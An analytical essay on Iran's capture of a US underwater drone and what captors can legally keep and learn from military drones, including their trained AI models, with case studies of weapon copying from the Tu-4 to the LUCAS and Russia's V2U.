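The Guards' navy announced that it had trapped "one of the most modern, intelligent and unmanned submarines" of the American army in a complex intelligence operation at dawn (Ali and Brock, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The Guards' spokesman, Brigadier General Hossein Mohebbi, claimed that no advanced technology could get past Iran's surveillance of the strait (IntelliNews, *Iran’s IRGC says seized US underwater drone could not evade IRGC surveillance*, 2026).

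Central Command spokesman Captain Tim Hawkins told Vincent that the drone had broken down while surveying the area and had drifted, "essentially dead in the water", for over a day before Iran announced the seizure. He said it was a defective older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. The Guards could have spotted a drifting drone, planned its recovery overnight and sent a boat at dawn, and a press officer could truthfully call that an intelligence operation. Their claim to have trapped a working submarine is harder to believe, because a working Dive-LD can dive out of a boat's reach. Designers commonly make underwater drones slightly buoyant so that a broken one floats up for its owner to collect, which also lets others take it. The American account therefore better explains how the Guards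 could seize the drone, but not why nobody retrieved or sank it in more than a day, although approaching the Iranian coast during a missile exchange would have been a large risk to take for a $2.5 million drone.

The claim that the drone was an "older model" is the weakest part of the American account. The type entered service with the US Navy's underwater drone unit only in April 2025, according to Binnie in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*. Rudaw reported that the Guards also described the vehicle as one the US military had received in 2025. Hawkins may have meant an early production version, but even that would have been in naval service for less than two years.

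Outsiders could identify the drone but confirm little else. *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* (Sutton, 2026) compares an Iranian photograph with a Dive-LD and finds the same flood holes, fastenings, transparent mast and X-shaped rudders. Later pictures showed the name on the hull as "DI E-LD", with the V missing. Iranian state television also released close-up footage of the sensors and body panels, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*. The images do not show where the Guards found the drone, whether it was working or what it had recorded. Sutton could not tell from the photograph which payload the drone carried, and Reuters could not verify Iran's claims.

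Two days earlier, on 6 September, the Guards claimed to have attacked an American naval drone that was trying to enter the strait, and Central Command called the claim "a total lie", according to *Iran claims strike on US navy drone, US says it's 'total lie'* (Rennolds and Barabas, 2026). That article describes the supposed target as a surface vessel, while Binnie describes it as an unmanned submarine. If it was a submarine, Iran may have damaged the drone and collected it later, since the date is close to that of the malfunction. But the Guards did not link the two events, although they had every reason to boast of this.

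### What Iran could learn from it

Iranian engineers can probably copy the mechanical parts. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that they "could definitely" do so, but that the software has built-in defences (*Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, 2026). Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy thought the capture could help the Guards improve their own designs. Sutton notes that Iran was a pioneer of armed underwater drones and supplied at least two types to the Houthi movement in Yemen. Sutton considers the Dive-LD much more sophisticated than any Iranian design and raises the possibility that Iran will share it with Russia or China.

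The data on board could also be useful. *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, lists navigation data and knowledge of the seabed among the possible gains. If the drone kept a log of its route, Iran could learn which stretches of seabed the Americans wanted to map, and so perhaps where they meant to clear mines or send ships. Central Command did not define "sensitive", and even an unclassified survey record could help an enemy decide where to lay more mines.

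According to Binnie, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey called the drone a "mass-produced attritable submarine" and said it had worked in the region for months and thousands of hours. Calling it attritable made the loss sound smaller than Central Command had, but its long service made the loss sound larger. That service is more consistent with a good machine that eventually broke down than with a defective one. It also suggests that the log, if Iran can read it, might cover more than one trip, unless the crew cleared the memory between missions.

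Iran celebrated the capture quickly but has been slower to report results. The day after the capture, Reuters quoted a post by Iran's embassy in Hyderabad promising an "unboxing ceremony" the next morning. In the latest known development, on 22 September, the Guards' spokesman said that reverse engineering would begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). The statement does not establish whether Iranian engineers have gained any access to the software.

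### When losing a drone is part of the plan

In a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, an Anduril spokesperson defended the Dive-LD, saying the company designed it "from the outset" for dangerous places where its loss is "an expected possibility". Trevithick (2026) accepts this point about the design in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* but still calls the capture significant.

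A small calculation shows when the argument works. Let *p* be the chance of losing the drone on one mission, *R* the price of replacing it, and *V* the value of what its loss exposes to the enemy. The expected loss per mission is

*L* = *p*(*R* + *V*)

Luckey's "thousands of hours" must mean at least 2,000, or about eight ten-day missions. One loss in eight or more missions is far too little evidence to estimate *p*, but it makes one in ten a reasonable illustrative figure. With *R* at $2.5 million and nothing of value on board, the expected loss is $250,000 per mission. If the drone exposes secrets worth $20 million, the expected loss rises to $2.25 million. If they are worth $200 million, it is about $20 million, nearly all of it from the secrets rather than the drone.

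The navy should send the drone whenever the mission is worth more than *L* and there is no better way to do the job. By that standard, the Dive-LD can be good value. Sandboxx points out that it costs about as much as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which can be used only once. A crewed minehunter in the same waters would put dozens of sailors within range of Iranian missiles.

An owner can lower *V* more easily than *p*. It can leave off its best sonar, erase the records after each trip and send its oldest vehicle to the riskiest places. Central Command claimed to have done roughly this, which amounts to claiming that *V* was close to zero. Whether that is true depends partly on what the drone reveals about other machines. Reuters reports that the Dive-LD was the testbed for Australia's much larger Ghost Shark submarine drone. If the two share software or parts, Iran may have learned something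 about both.

The value of what is exposed, *V*, also depends on the size of the fleet. If exposing one drone's weaknesses costs the owner $100,000 for every other drone that shares them, *V* is $1.1 million for a fleet of 12 and about $20 million for a fleet of 200. Anduril planned to raise its capacity from 12 vehicles a year to 200, which would cut the time needed to replace one from a month to less than two days. Mass production therefore makes a lost hull easier to replace but increases the harm from exposing the shared software. Most of that harm comes from the first capture. Iran would learn little from a second Dive-LD unless Anduril had changed the design in the meantime, and usually nobody learns anything from a drone that sinks in deep water.

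The formula leaves out embarrassment, which was probably Iran's largest immediate gain. Iran's embassy in Ghana wrote that the Guards had picked the drone up "like a plastic bottle in a fishing net". Analysts told Reuters that the capture was a propaganda victory for Iran but unlikely to give it a decisive military advantage. More practically, an owner that announces it expects to lose its drones and won't fight for them gives rivals less reason to leave them alone.

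### What the law protects in peacetime

Under the rule of sovereign immunity, one state may not seize another state's warships or certain other government property in peacetime. The main source of the rule is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts most of its rules on navigation as customary law. An American underwater drone could claim protection as a warship, as another kind of government ship, or as government equipment.

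The claim that a drone is a warship is the weakest. Article 29 of the convention requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and have a crew under military discipline. A drone can meet the first two conditions. To meet the other two, an officer and operators on another ship or on land would have to count as its commander and crew. That reading is possible, but the article was plainly written for ships with sailors on board.

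Article 96 gives the same immunity on the high seas to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. It does not mention a crew, so a navy's survey drone qualifies if it is a ship, a term the convention never defines. Article 20 slightly supports the American position, because it requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" to surface and show their flag in another state's territorial sea, which suggests that the drafters thought of such vehicles as things that navigate. This argument is stronger for a propeller-driven Dive-LD, which resembles a small submarine, than for a glider, which drifts up and down measuring salt and looks more like an instrument.

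Even if an underwater drone is only an instrument, it is still property, and a navy has no general right to take another navy's equipment, such as its buoys. But equipment lacks a ship's navigation rights, such as the right of ships and aircraft to pass through international straits. These rights matter to the United States, which may be why the Pentagon in 2016 called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" rather than just American property.

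The Pentagon argued that the glider was clearly marked and was working lawfully in international waters, with its mother ship close by. James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo, two American specialists in the law of the sea, agreed in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* (2016), arguing that the seizure breached the glider's immunity and interfered with the freedom of the seas.

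China's defence ministry gave a different account, saying that a Chinese crew had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. According to the ministry, the crew examined the device and recognized it as American, and China then decided to return it. The ministry accused the United States of hyping up the matter and said it firmly opposed American surveys and reconnaissance in "waters facing China". The two countries have long disagreed about such surveys. China maintains that foreign militaries need a coastal state's permission to survey its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore, while the United States says they do not.

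China's safety explanation is difficult to accept, because a crew that finds an object 500 yards from a survey ship, and hears that ship asking for it over the radio, knows whose it is. China's complaint about American surveys also does little to justify the seizure, since the glider was off the Philippine coast, where the Philippines would normally have the economic zone. But the law does not clearly support the American description of the glider as a "vessel". China did not contest that description in public, and no court ruled on it.

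Iran did much the same in 2022. In late August one of its ships began towing away a Saildrone, a small uncrewed sailing vessel that the US Navy was using for surveillance in the Gulf. The Americans sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone. The Maritime Executive reports that a few days later an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day at the urging of American forces. Iranian state television said the drones had been a danger to shipping.

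In all three peacetime incidents, the captor cited safety or gave the machine back without claiming a right to keep it. This is modest evidence that states accept some form of immunity for uncrewed vessels, though in 2022 the nearby warships may have mattered more than the law. The RQ-170 is an exception because Iran took it inside its own territory, where it had a much stronger argument for keeping it.

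### What the law allows in war

Sovereign immunity does not protect military equipment from an enemy in an armed conflict. Weapons and equipment captured on the battlefield, known as war booty, immediately become the property of the capturing state. The written source usually cited is Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which lets an occupying army take movable property of the enemy state that can serve military operations.

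Read literally, that article covers an army occupying land, and the Dive-LD was at sea, but naval custom leads to the same result. A state that captures an enemy warship owns it immediately, whereas it has to take a merchant ship before a prize court, which decides whether the capture was lawful. So it makes hardly any difference here whether an underwater drone is a vessel or a piece of equipment, though that question mattered a great deal in 2016. Either way, Iran could keep an American military drone that it captured during the war.

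It is harder to determine what Iran acquires along with the hull. Samuel White, a military law researcher at UNSW Canberra, addressed this question in *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), which the Lieber Institute published eleven days before the capture. White argues that because an autonomous drone's hardware and software are both military property, a captor may extract and study its AI model, just as it may dismantle a radar. The captor can then retrain the model and even put it into unrelated weapons. White concludes that the captor acquires learning more than property, something like an enemy's institutional experience.

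White does not think this calls for new rules on capture. The existing ones are broad enough to permit most of it, in his view, but lawyers need to change their idea of what capture is. He also points out that a drone may carry only a fraction of the AI it depends on, while a captured military server could hold many models without a weapon in sight. (His ancient example is the corvus, the boarding bridge that Rome used against Carthage. The Romans invented that themselves. A better example from the same war is the Carthaginian warship that, according to the historian Polybius, ran aground and served them as the pattern for their first large fleet.)

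His account of the law is persuasive, but he overstates how much a captor gains. He describes a model's weights as thousands or perhaps millions of operational decisions in mathematical form. For a mine-recognition model, the weights more likely reflect a large collection of labelled sonar images, which the captor does not get. He also suggests that a model's military value may grow exponentially after capture, but gives no evidence, and a captor without similar data would struggle to improve the model at all.

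The idea of learning better explains what happens when a captor gives something back. A captor that copies a drone's memory before returning it keeps whatever the memory held, so the owner doesn't regain its earlier position as it would with a returned ship. The same problem could arise after a war, because Article 53 also allows an army to seize privately owned war material if it restores the property and settles compensation when peace comes. If a company still owns the software in a drone that it sold to a navy, it is unclear how an enemy could restore a model that it has copied, retrained and installed in its own torpedoes.

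White connects this to the duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop, acquire or adopt. White asks whether a captured model counts as new if the captor has substantially retrained it, and warns that the enemy's original review may help little.

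There are good reasons to think it does. Suppose that a model mistakes one merchant ship in a hundred for a warship, and that the captor retrains it to recognize a different navy. The new error rate could be one in a thousand or one in five, and the old tests cannot show which. If reviewers approved the weapon because of its low error rate, they no longer have grounds for that approval. The practical objection is that armies may update their models every few weeks, and if each small change required a full review, they would either stop updating or stop reviewing properly. A workable rule would require a new review when the model gets a new task, a new environment or control over a different weapon, and a shorter set of repeat tests after other changes.

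The review requirement may not depend on retraining. Article 36 covers weapons that a state acquires as well as those it develops, and a captured weapon is new to the captor when it enters service. On that reading, Iran would need to review a captured targeting model even if it changed nothing. But neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. Russia and China are parties, so the article would bind them if Iran passed them the technology and they used it in a weapon.

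### Rules for encounters between autonomous machines

None of these rules covers how an autonomous vessel should behave when a foreign warship approaches it, or what the warship's crew should expect. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement to fill this gap. They wanted to reduce the risk that a machine's mistake starts a fight, and to make it easier to tell whether a government intended what its machine did.

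Horowitz and Scharre's main model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses. Both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. They also met regularly to review incidents. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on maritime prize law, which for centuries governed how ships at war could stop and seize other vessels. A captain months away from home had to act without asking the government, and common rules made such captains more predictable. An autonomous vessel out of radio contact is in a similar position.

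A version for autonomous machines would need to be more exact. "Keep well clear" is enough for an experienced officer, but a programmer needs a distance, a speed and a rule for what to do if both vessels turn the same way. The parties would have to agree on lights or radio signals that identify an uncrewed vessel. They might also have to disclose some of its responses in advance, for example that it will surface and stop if a ship blocks its path, or fire back if fired on. The agreement would also need a procedure for drones that break down or drift if it is to help in a case like the Bowditch's, covering whom to call, how long to wait, and how soon to return the machine unopened.

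The glider incident shows that a general code does little without such details. In 2014 the United States, China and other Pacific navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures. The code was written for vessels with someone on board to answer the radio. Two years later the Chinese crew answered the Bowditch's radio call but still kept the glider.

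States have several reasons to refuse a stricter agreement. Predictable machines are easy to exploit. If every American drone must turn away from a ship that comes within 500 metres, a few fishing boats can herd one out of an area or into a net. Requiring underwater drones to identify themselves would be worse still, because many are useful only while undetected. Verification would also be difficult. An owner can change a vehicle's behaviour with a software update, and an inspector who examined the software thoroughly enough to prevent cheating would learn what a rival hopes to learn by capturing the vehicle.

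Before China and the United States could agree on how to treat a survey drone, they would also have to agree on where it may go, which they have argued about for more than twenty years. The Soviet and American navies had a stronger motive to settle their differences in 1972 because every collision put their sailors at risk. A collision between two drones kills nobody, so it puts less pressure on either government to negotiate.

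## From Iran's Shahed to the American LUCAS: how far copying goes

Iran copies what it captures, and so do other countries. The designers of the American LUCAS drone (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System) worked from Iran's Shahed-136. Both drones have a triangular wing and a rear propeller, and both destroy themselves on their targets. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reports that American forces first used LUCAS in combat when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

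The LUCAS is an unusually useful case for studying reverse engineering, because the Americans admit that they copied the Shahed and the LUCAS has since seen combat. However, neither drone is a strategic asset, and a basic Shahed is not AI-controlled, since it flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

### From a captured Shahed to a production line

Sources disagree about which captured drone the Americans studied. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America," but did not say where it was captured (EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2026)). Brett Velicovich, a former American soldier who founded a drone company, said in DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’* that the design came from Iranian drones captured in Ukraine.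 Threat Beat's *Ukraine is helping the U.S. catch up with modern warfare* also traces it to wrecked Shahed-136s that Ukrainian troops recovered. But RBC-Ukraine's *US may have used Ukrainian drone concepts* reports that the Americans worked from an intact Shahed-131, a smaller relative of the 136. NV's *U.S. deploys its own Shahed drone derivative* agrees and credits the outlet Defense Express, so the two reports may share a source.

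The LUCAS's size does not show which Shahed model its engineers copied, because it falls between the two. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes an early Russian-marked Shahed-136 as about 3.5 metres long with a 2.5-metre wingspan. The Shahed-131 measures roughly 2.6 by 2.2 metres. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* gives the American drone's size as about 3 by 2.4 metres. The copied drone most likely came from Ukraine, because Russia has fired thousands of Shaheds at it and many came down in recoverable pieces. The engineers may also have used more than one drone.

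SpektreWorks, a company in Phoenix, Arizona, built a drone called the FLM 136 so that air defence crews could practise against something that flew like a Shahed. Parsch (2025) concludes in *SpektreWorks LUCAS* that LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, is most likely an armed version of the FLM 136. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented LUCAS at the Pentagon in July 2025, and Stone, Jeans and Roulette (2026) of Reuters report that it was used in combat only eight months later.

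In December 2025, Central Command announced that it had sent a squadron of LUCAS drones to the Middle East. *U.S. military gives Iran a taste of its own medicine* (Ma, 2026) notes that the US Navy launched one from a ship in the Persian Gulf the same month. *The US announced its deployment to the Middle East*, a blog post about the squadron, quotes the US military as saying that the intended warhead "isn't constructed yet", so the drones that struck Iran may have carried a substitute.

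How well the LUCAS drones performed is unclear. Cooper called them "indispensable", but a Central Command spokesman would not tell DefenseScoop how many the command had fired, and nobody has published an independent assessment of the damage. Velicovich guessed that the drones had probably hit Iran's Shahed factories.

The Pentagon was satisfied enough with LUCAS to plan mass production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Each drone costs about $35,000. Stone and colleagues report that the government owns the design, so it can hire manufacturers besides SpektreWorks. In November, the robotics company Machina won a $9 million contract to show that it can build LUCAS drones in remote places, using robots in shipping containers (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026). The US Army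 wants to fire such drones at warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe, according to Trevithick and Altman's *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (2026).

Production has been slower than the design work. A War Department statement in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) says that Central Command received over 1,300 one-way attack drones between January and early November, without saying how many were LUCAS. That is about four a day, while Russia's target for its own Shaheds was up to 1,000 a day. The American figure covers deliveries to only one region, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it, so copying the Shahed's design was evidently much easier than building the capacity to mass-produce it.

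### What the Americans copied and what they added

The Americans copied the Shahed's shape and, more importantly, the idea of a slow, cheap, long-range drone that an army can fire in large numbers. The copying seems to have been less exact than Sandboxx claims when it says that they reverse-engineered the Shahed "component for component". By Sandboxx's own figures, the FLM 136 target drone carries up to 40 pounds (18 kilograms) and flies for about six hours at 55 knots, which gives it a range of some 610 kilometres. Most estimates give the Shahed-136 a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms and a range of well over 1,000 kilometres. These numbers better fit RBC-Ukraine's description of LUCAS as a drone that shares only some external features and parts with the Shahed, although the armed version may differ from the target drone.

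It is unclear whether the engine is a copy. LUCAS has a small piston engine, as the Shahed does, but the Americans have not published its origin. The Shahed's own engine is a clone of a German one, the Limbach L550E, according to CSIS. Analysts told Stone and colleagues that the whole drone is probably a copy of Israel's Harpy, which China and Taiwan have also copied, and its shape resembles a German anti-radar drone from the 1980s. With so many countries managing it, a simple airframe is clearly not hard to reproduce. (The United States had done this before. In 1944 its engineers copied Germany's V-1 flying bomb. Sandboxx says that American forces then used the copy against Japan, but the war ended before they could.)

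Most of the American additions concern communication. A basic Shahed can hit only a fixed target whose position its crew knew at launch. Militarnyi reports that LUCAS can send back live video by satellite, which lets an operator choose a new target mid-flight. The enemy could try to jam that link. LUCAS drones can also pass messages to each other, and software from a company called Noda lets one operator direct a group of them. DefenseScoop adds that they have "autonomy, anti-jamming and swarming capabilities". No public evidence shows whether any of this runs on a trained model aboard the drone, and "autonomy" could mean little more than an autopilot.

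Iran may already have had a chance to study these additions. On 2 March 2026, a social media account posted images of what it said was an almost intact LUCAS recovered in Iraq. An image from the same date in OSMP (2026), an online archive in which specialists identify munitions from photographs, shows a LUCAS with what looks like a Starlink satellite antenna. Elon Musk said the drone uses Starshield, a separate network for the US government.

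The photographs are good evidence that someone found a largely undamaged LUCAS. The evidence that it was in Iraq is weaker, because OSMP gives no location and the claim comes from the social media post. Iraq is plausible, since it lies between Iran and several American bases, and militias allied with Iran operate there. Nobody has shown that the drone reached Iranian engineers. If it did, they gained a variation on their own airframe with an American radio, and the operator of the radio's network can refuse to serve a captured terminal.

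### The Soviet copy of the B-29

Copying a more complex aircraft took a national effort even in the 1940s. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy. Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart, flew another for training and kept the third as a reference. About 900 factories and institutes took part, producing some 105,000 drawings. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, roughly two years after Stalin's order. Soviet factories built more than 800 of them.

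Even the aluminium was hard to copy, because American mills rolled sheets in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills worked in millimetres. A sheet one sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.5875 millimetres. Using 1.5-millimetre metal instead would make a part more than 5 per cent thinner and might make it too weak, while using thicker metal throughout would make the bomber too heavy. The engineers therefore had to work out how much strength each part needed, which they could not learn by measuring it. The Tu-4 had Soviet guns and a Soviet engine rather than copies, and the engine's designers had learned their trade by building American engines under licence in the 1930s.

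The Tu-4 came closer to being a strategic asset than any other copy discussed here. It was the first Soviet bomber that could carry an atomic bomb to the United States, though only on a one-way flight, and one dropped a live atomic bomb in a test in 1951. But it was a faithful copy of the American B-29, a 1944 bomber, and was already going out of date when the Soviet Union had it in large numbers. By 1951, Soviet jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea.

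### Why a stealth fighter is harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this kind of copying has become much harder. They say a rising power can save time and money by imitating the leader only if it already has the skills and industry to use what it learns, and if the leader's know-how is easy to transfer. Both conditions often held a century ago, they argue, but modern weapons have become too complex for either to hold. Their view contradicts that of many scholars of international relations, who assume that imitation brings these savings.

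Part of the difficulty is getting all the components to work together. According to the Gillis, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. With *n* components, the number of pairs that could interfere with each other is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

A system with 500 components has about 125,000 pairs of components, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. The components in most pairs never affect each other, but designers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Tiny errors can also matter a great deal, as three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

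Having the plans does not solve this, because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. An engineer may know that one version of a part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. The Gillis' best example is Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads. When the United States needed more of it, few records of the process survived and almost all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million, even though the country was copying its own material and no enemy was keeping secrets from it.

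Copiers also need the right industry. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. The Soviet Union eventually bought better machines from Japan's Toshiba, with controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules. This supports the Gillis' point that the stolen information was not enough, but it also shows that a copier can sometimes buy the equipment it lacks.

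The Gillis test their argument on two cases. The first is Germany's response to the British battleship Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete when it was launched in 1906. Germany produced comparable ships within three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships and its navy had ignored early reports about the new design. The two fleets' gunnery was about equally accurate at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets.

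China found the American F-22 stealth fighter much harder to copy, although it had more help. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that had come down in Serbia in 1999. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began. The Gillis judged it inferior to the F-22, with weaker engines and a shape that was easier to detect from the sides and rear. China spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015, and one of the new engines exploded in a ground test.

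The Gillis write that imitation made the J-20 only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than the F-22, but their figures of $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22 give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. That is still modest for a country with so much stolen information, and the Gillis do not consider the two aircraft equally good.

### How well the argument holds up

Robert Farley, an American scholar of military technology, granted in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Gillis' argument is strong for very advanced systems that draw on many parts of industry. But he questioned whether a battleship and a stealth fighter are comparable, because the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required new research. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Dreadnought's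 turbines and gunnery instruments were also new, and that the F-22 improved on earlier aircraft too.

Their reply narrows the difference between the weapons, but the countries also differed. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial power, and the Gillis themselves credit its success partly to its chemical industry and Krupp's steel. China in the late 1990s was far poorer and had mainly built Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It might have struggled to match the F-22 even if fighters had been no more complex than battleships. Two cases are too few to show how much of the delay came from complexity.

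Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. In the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the Gillis answered that second place may be worth little, because a small flaw can let an enemy's radar find the aircraft. That is a good answer if the enemy is the United States, but an imperfect stealth fighter could still be a great advantage against an air force with older radars.

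The journal that had published the original article later printed responses from Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, along with the Gillis' answer, as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Horowitz was one of the scholars the Gillis had criticized. They quoted his view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and his warning that military technology could become "lootable" as armies rely more on commercial products. Horowitz's work on how military innovations spread puts more weight on whether an army can pay for a new weapon and reorganize itself to use it. The Gillis think that building the weapon is the obstacle, and that civilian industry helps less than it used to because military requirements have become so specialized.

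LUCAS fits Horowitz's view, while the J-20 fits the Gillis'. The Shahed is simple and has few demanding parts, so a small company could copy it quickly. The Gillis were writing about state-of-the-art weapons, so LUCAS does not refute their conclusion, but it does make that conclusion less reassuring for the United States. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli said that earlier fears about the spread of drones now looked "surreal" and that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. Three years later, Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, which are much simpler than the drones he had in mind.

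The Gillis' account of China is also out of date. China has since introduced another stealth fighter, the J-35A. It looks so much like the American F-35 that General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that one could see where the blueprints had come from. The resemblance does not prove that the copy performs as well, because, as War on the Rocks argues, a weapon's shape is a poor guide to its quality. But the Gillis claimed only that catching up would be slow and expensive, not that China would fail. A second stealth fighter is consistent with that claim, and a reminder that slow copying can still succeed.

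### Which parts of an autonomous weapon copy easily

The Gillis expected AI and autonomy to make imitation even harder, because both add software and require expertise in more fields. They also thought AI could complement human intuition in engineering but not replace it. AI has become far better at engineering and programming since 2019, so it may now help someone copying a weapon work out some of what the original designers never wrote down.

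A trained model is also an exception to their argument about tacit knowledge. They quote the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and colleagues as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Nobody can fully explain how a good recognition model tells a tank from a truck, but its weights are written down, and a copy of them is exact. Tupolev's engineers had to decide how thick each sheet of aluminium should be, whereas someone copying a file has no such decisions to make. (Distillation is a less exact way to copy a model.)

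Running the model on another machine is harder. In the notation used earlier, a model calculates *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*) from an image *x* and the model's weights *w*. The image depends on the camera as well as the scene, so *x* = *g*(*s*), where *s* is the scene and *g* is what the camera does to it. Training fits *w* to images from one kind of camera. If a captor uses a camera with a different lens or sensitivity to heat, *g* changes, so the same tank produces a different *x* and the model may miss it. The captor can get the same camera, adjust its images to resemble the training images, or retrain the model. Both retraining the model and testing whether it works require labelled images from the new camera.

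The speed of the drone's computer also matters. At LUCAS's top speed of about 100 knots, a drone covers 51 metres a second. A computer that analyses 30 images a second updates the target's position every 1.7 metres of flight, while one that analyses only three updates it every 17 metres, which may be too seldom to hit a moving vehicle. Most countries are far from able to make a better chip, but they may be able to buy one, since the same American processors are found in both Russian and Ukrainian drones.

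Finally, the autopilot has to turn the model's answer into the right movement. This is fairly easy on a slow, stable drone, but it is part of the hardest engineering in a stealth aircraft. According to the Gillis, the F-117 was so unstable that it "could not even taxi straight" without its flight control software.

| Part of the weapon | How easily a rival can copy it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
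| Simple airframe and piston engine | Easily | Producing enough of them |
| Stealth shape and coatings | The shape easily, the performance with great difficulty | Precise manufacturing and materials |
| Advanced jet engine | With great difficulty | Tacit knowledge and specialized industry |
| Trained weights | Exactly, once the rival has the file | Matching cameras, computers and data |
| Computer chips | Hardly at all, but a rival can often buy them | Export controls |
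| Flight control software | Exactly as a file, but it suits only the original aircraft | Adapting and testing it |
| Software that directs a group of drones | Only partly from a captured drone | Much of it may run elsewhere |

Copied weights are therefore most useful to a rival when the rest of the weapon is cheap and commercially available, as with a small attack drone that uses an ordinary camera and an off-the-shelf processor. A rival that stole a stealth aircraft's recognition model would still have to build the aircraft.

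Robotic factories could make airframes a little easier to copy. Machina is developing a metal airframe for LUCAS-type drones (Singsit, 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones*). Robots that shape metal follow digital instructions, which a rival with the same robots could steal instead of measuring a wreck. In the interview with Gady, Andrea Gilli similarly conceded that 3D printing might make some components easier to reproduce because it puts technical details into a standard form, but he did not expect it to help with engines, radars or complete weapons.

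## Russia's AI-guided drones in Ukraine: what a captured model reveals

A rival can copy a trained model perfectly if it can get the file off the machine, and the war in Ukraine gives engineers regular chances to try. Since early 2025, Russia has been using drones that seem to pick their own targets, and some come down largely intact. These drones are not strategic assets, because they are cheap and Russia expects to lose them. But unlike the RQ-170 or a basic Shahed, they appear to depend on a trained model, and Ukrainian specialists have publicly described what they found inside.

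### What the V2U carries

The V2U is a small propeller-driven attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and a warhead of roughly three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us and later became an adviser to the defence minister.

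HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, described the V2U drone in June 2025. It had a camera, a 128-gigabyte drive and a Jetson Orin, one of Nvidia's small onboard computers. It also had an LTE modem, which connects to mobile phone networks, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* quotes HUR as saying that the single GPS module "probably" meant Russia had given up on satellite navigation, and that the drone "presumably" compared its camera images with stored photographs of the area.

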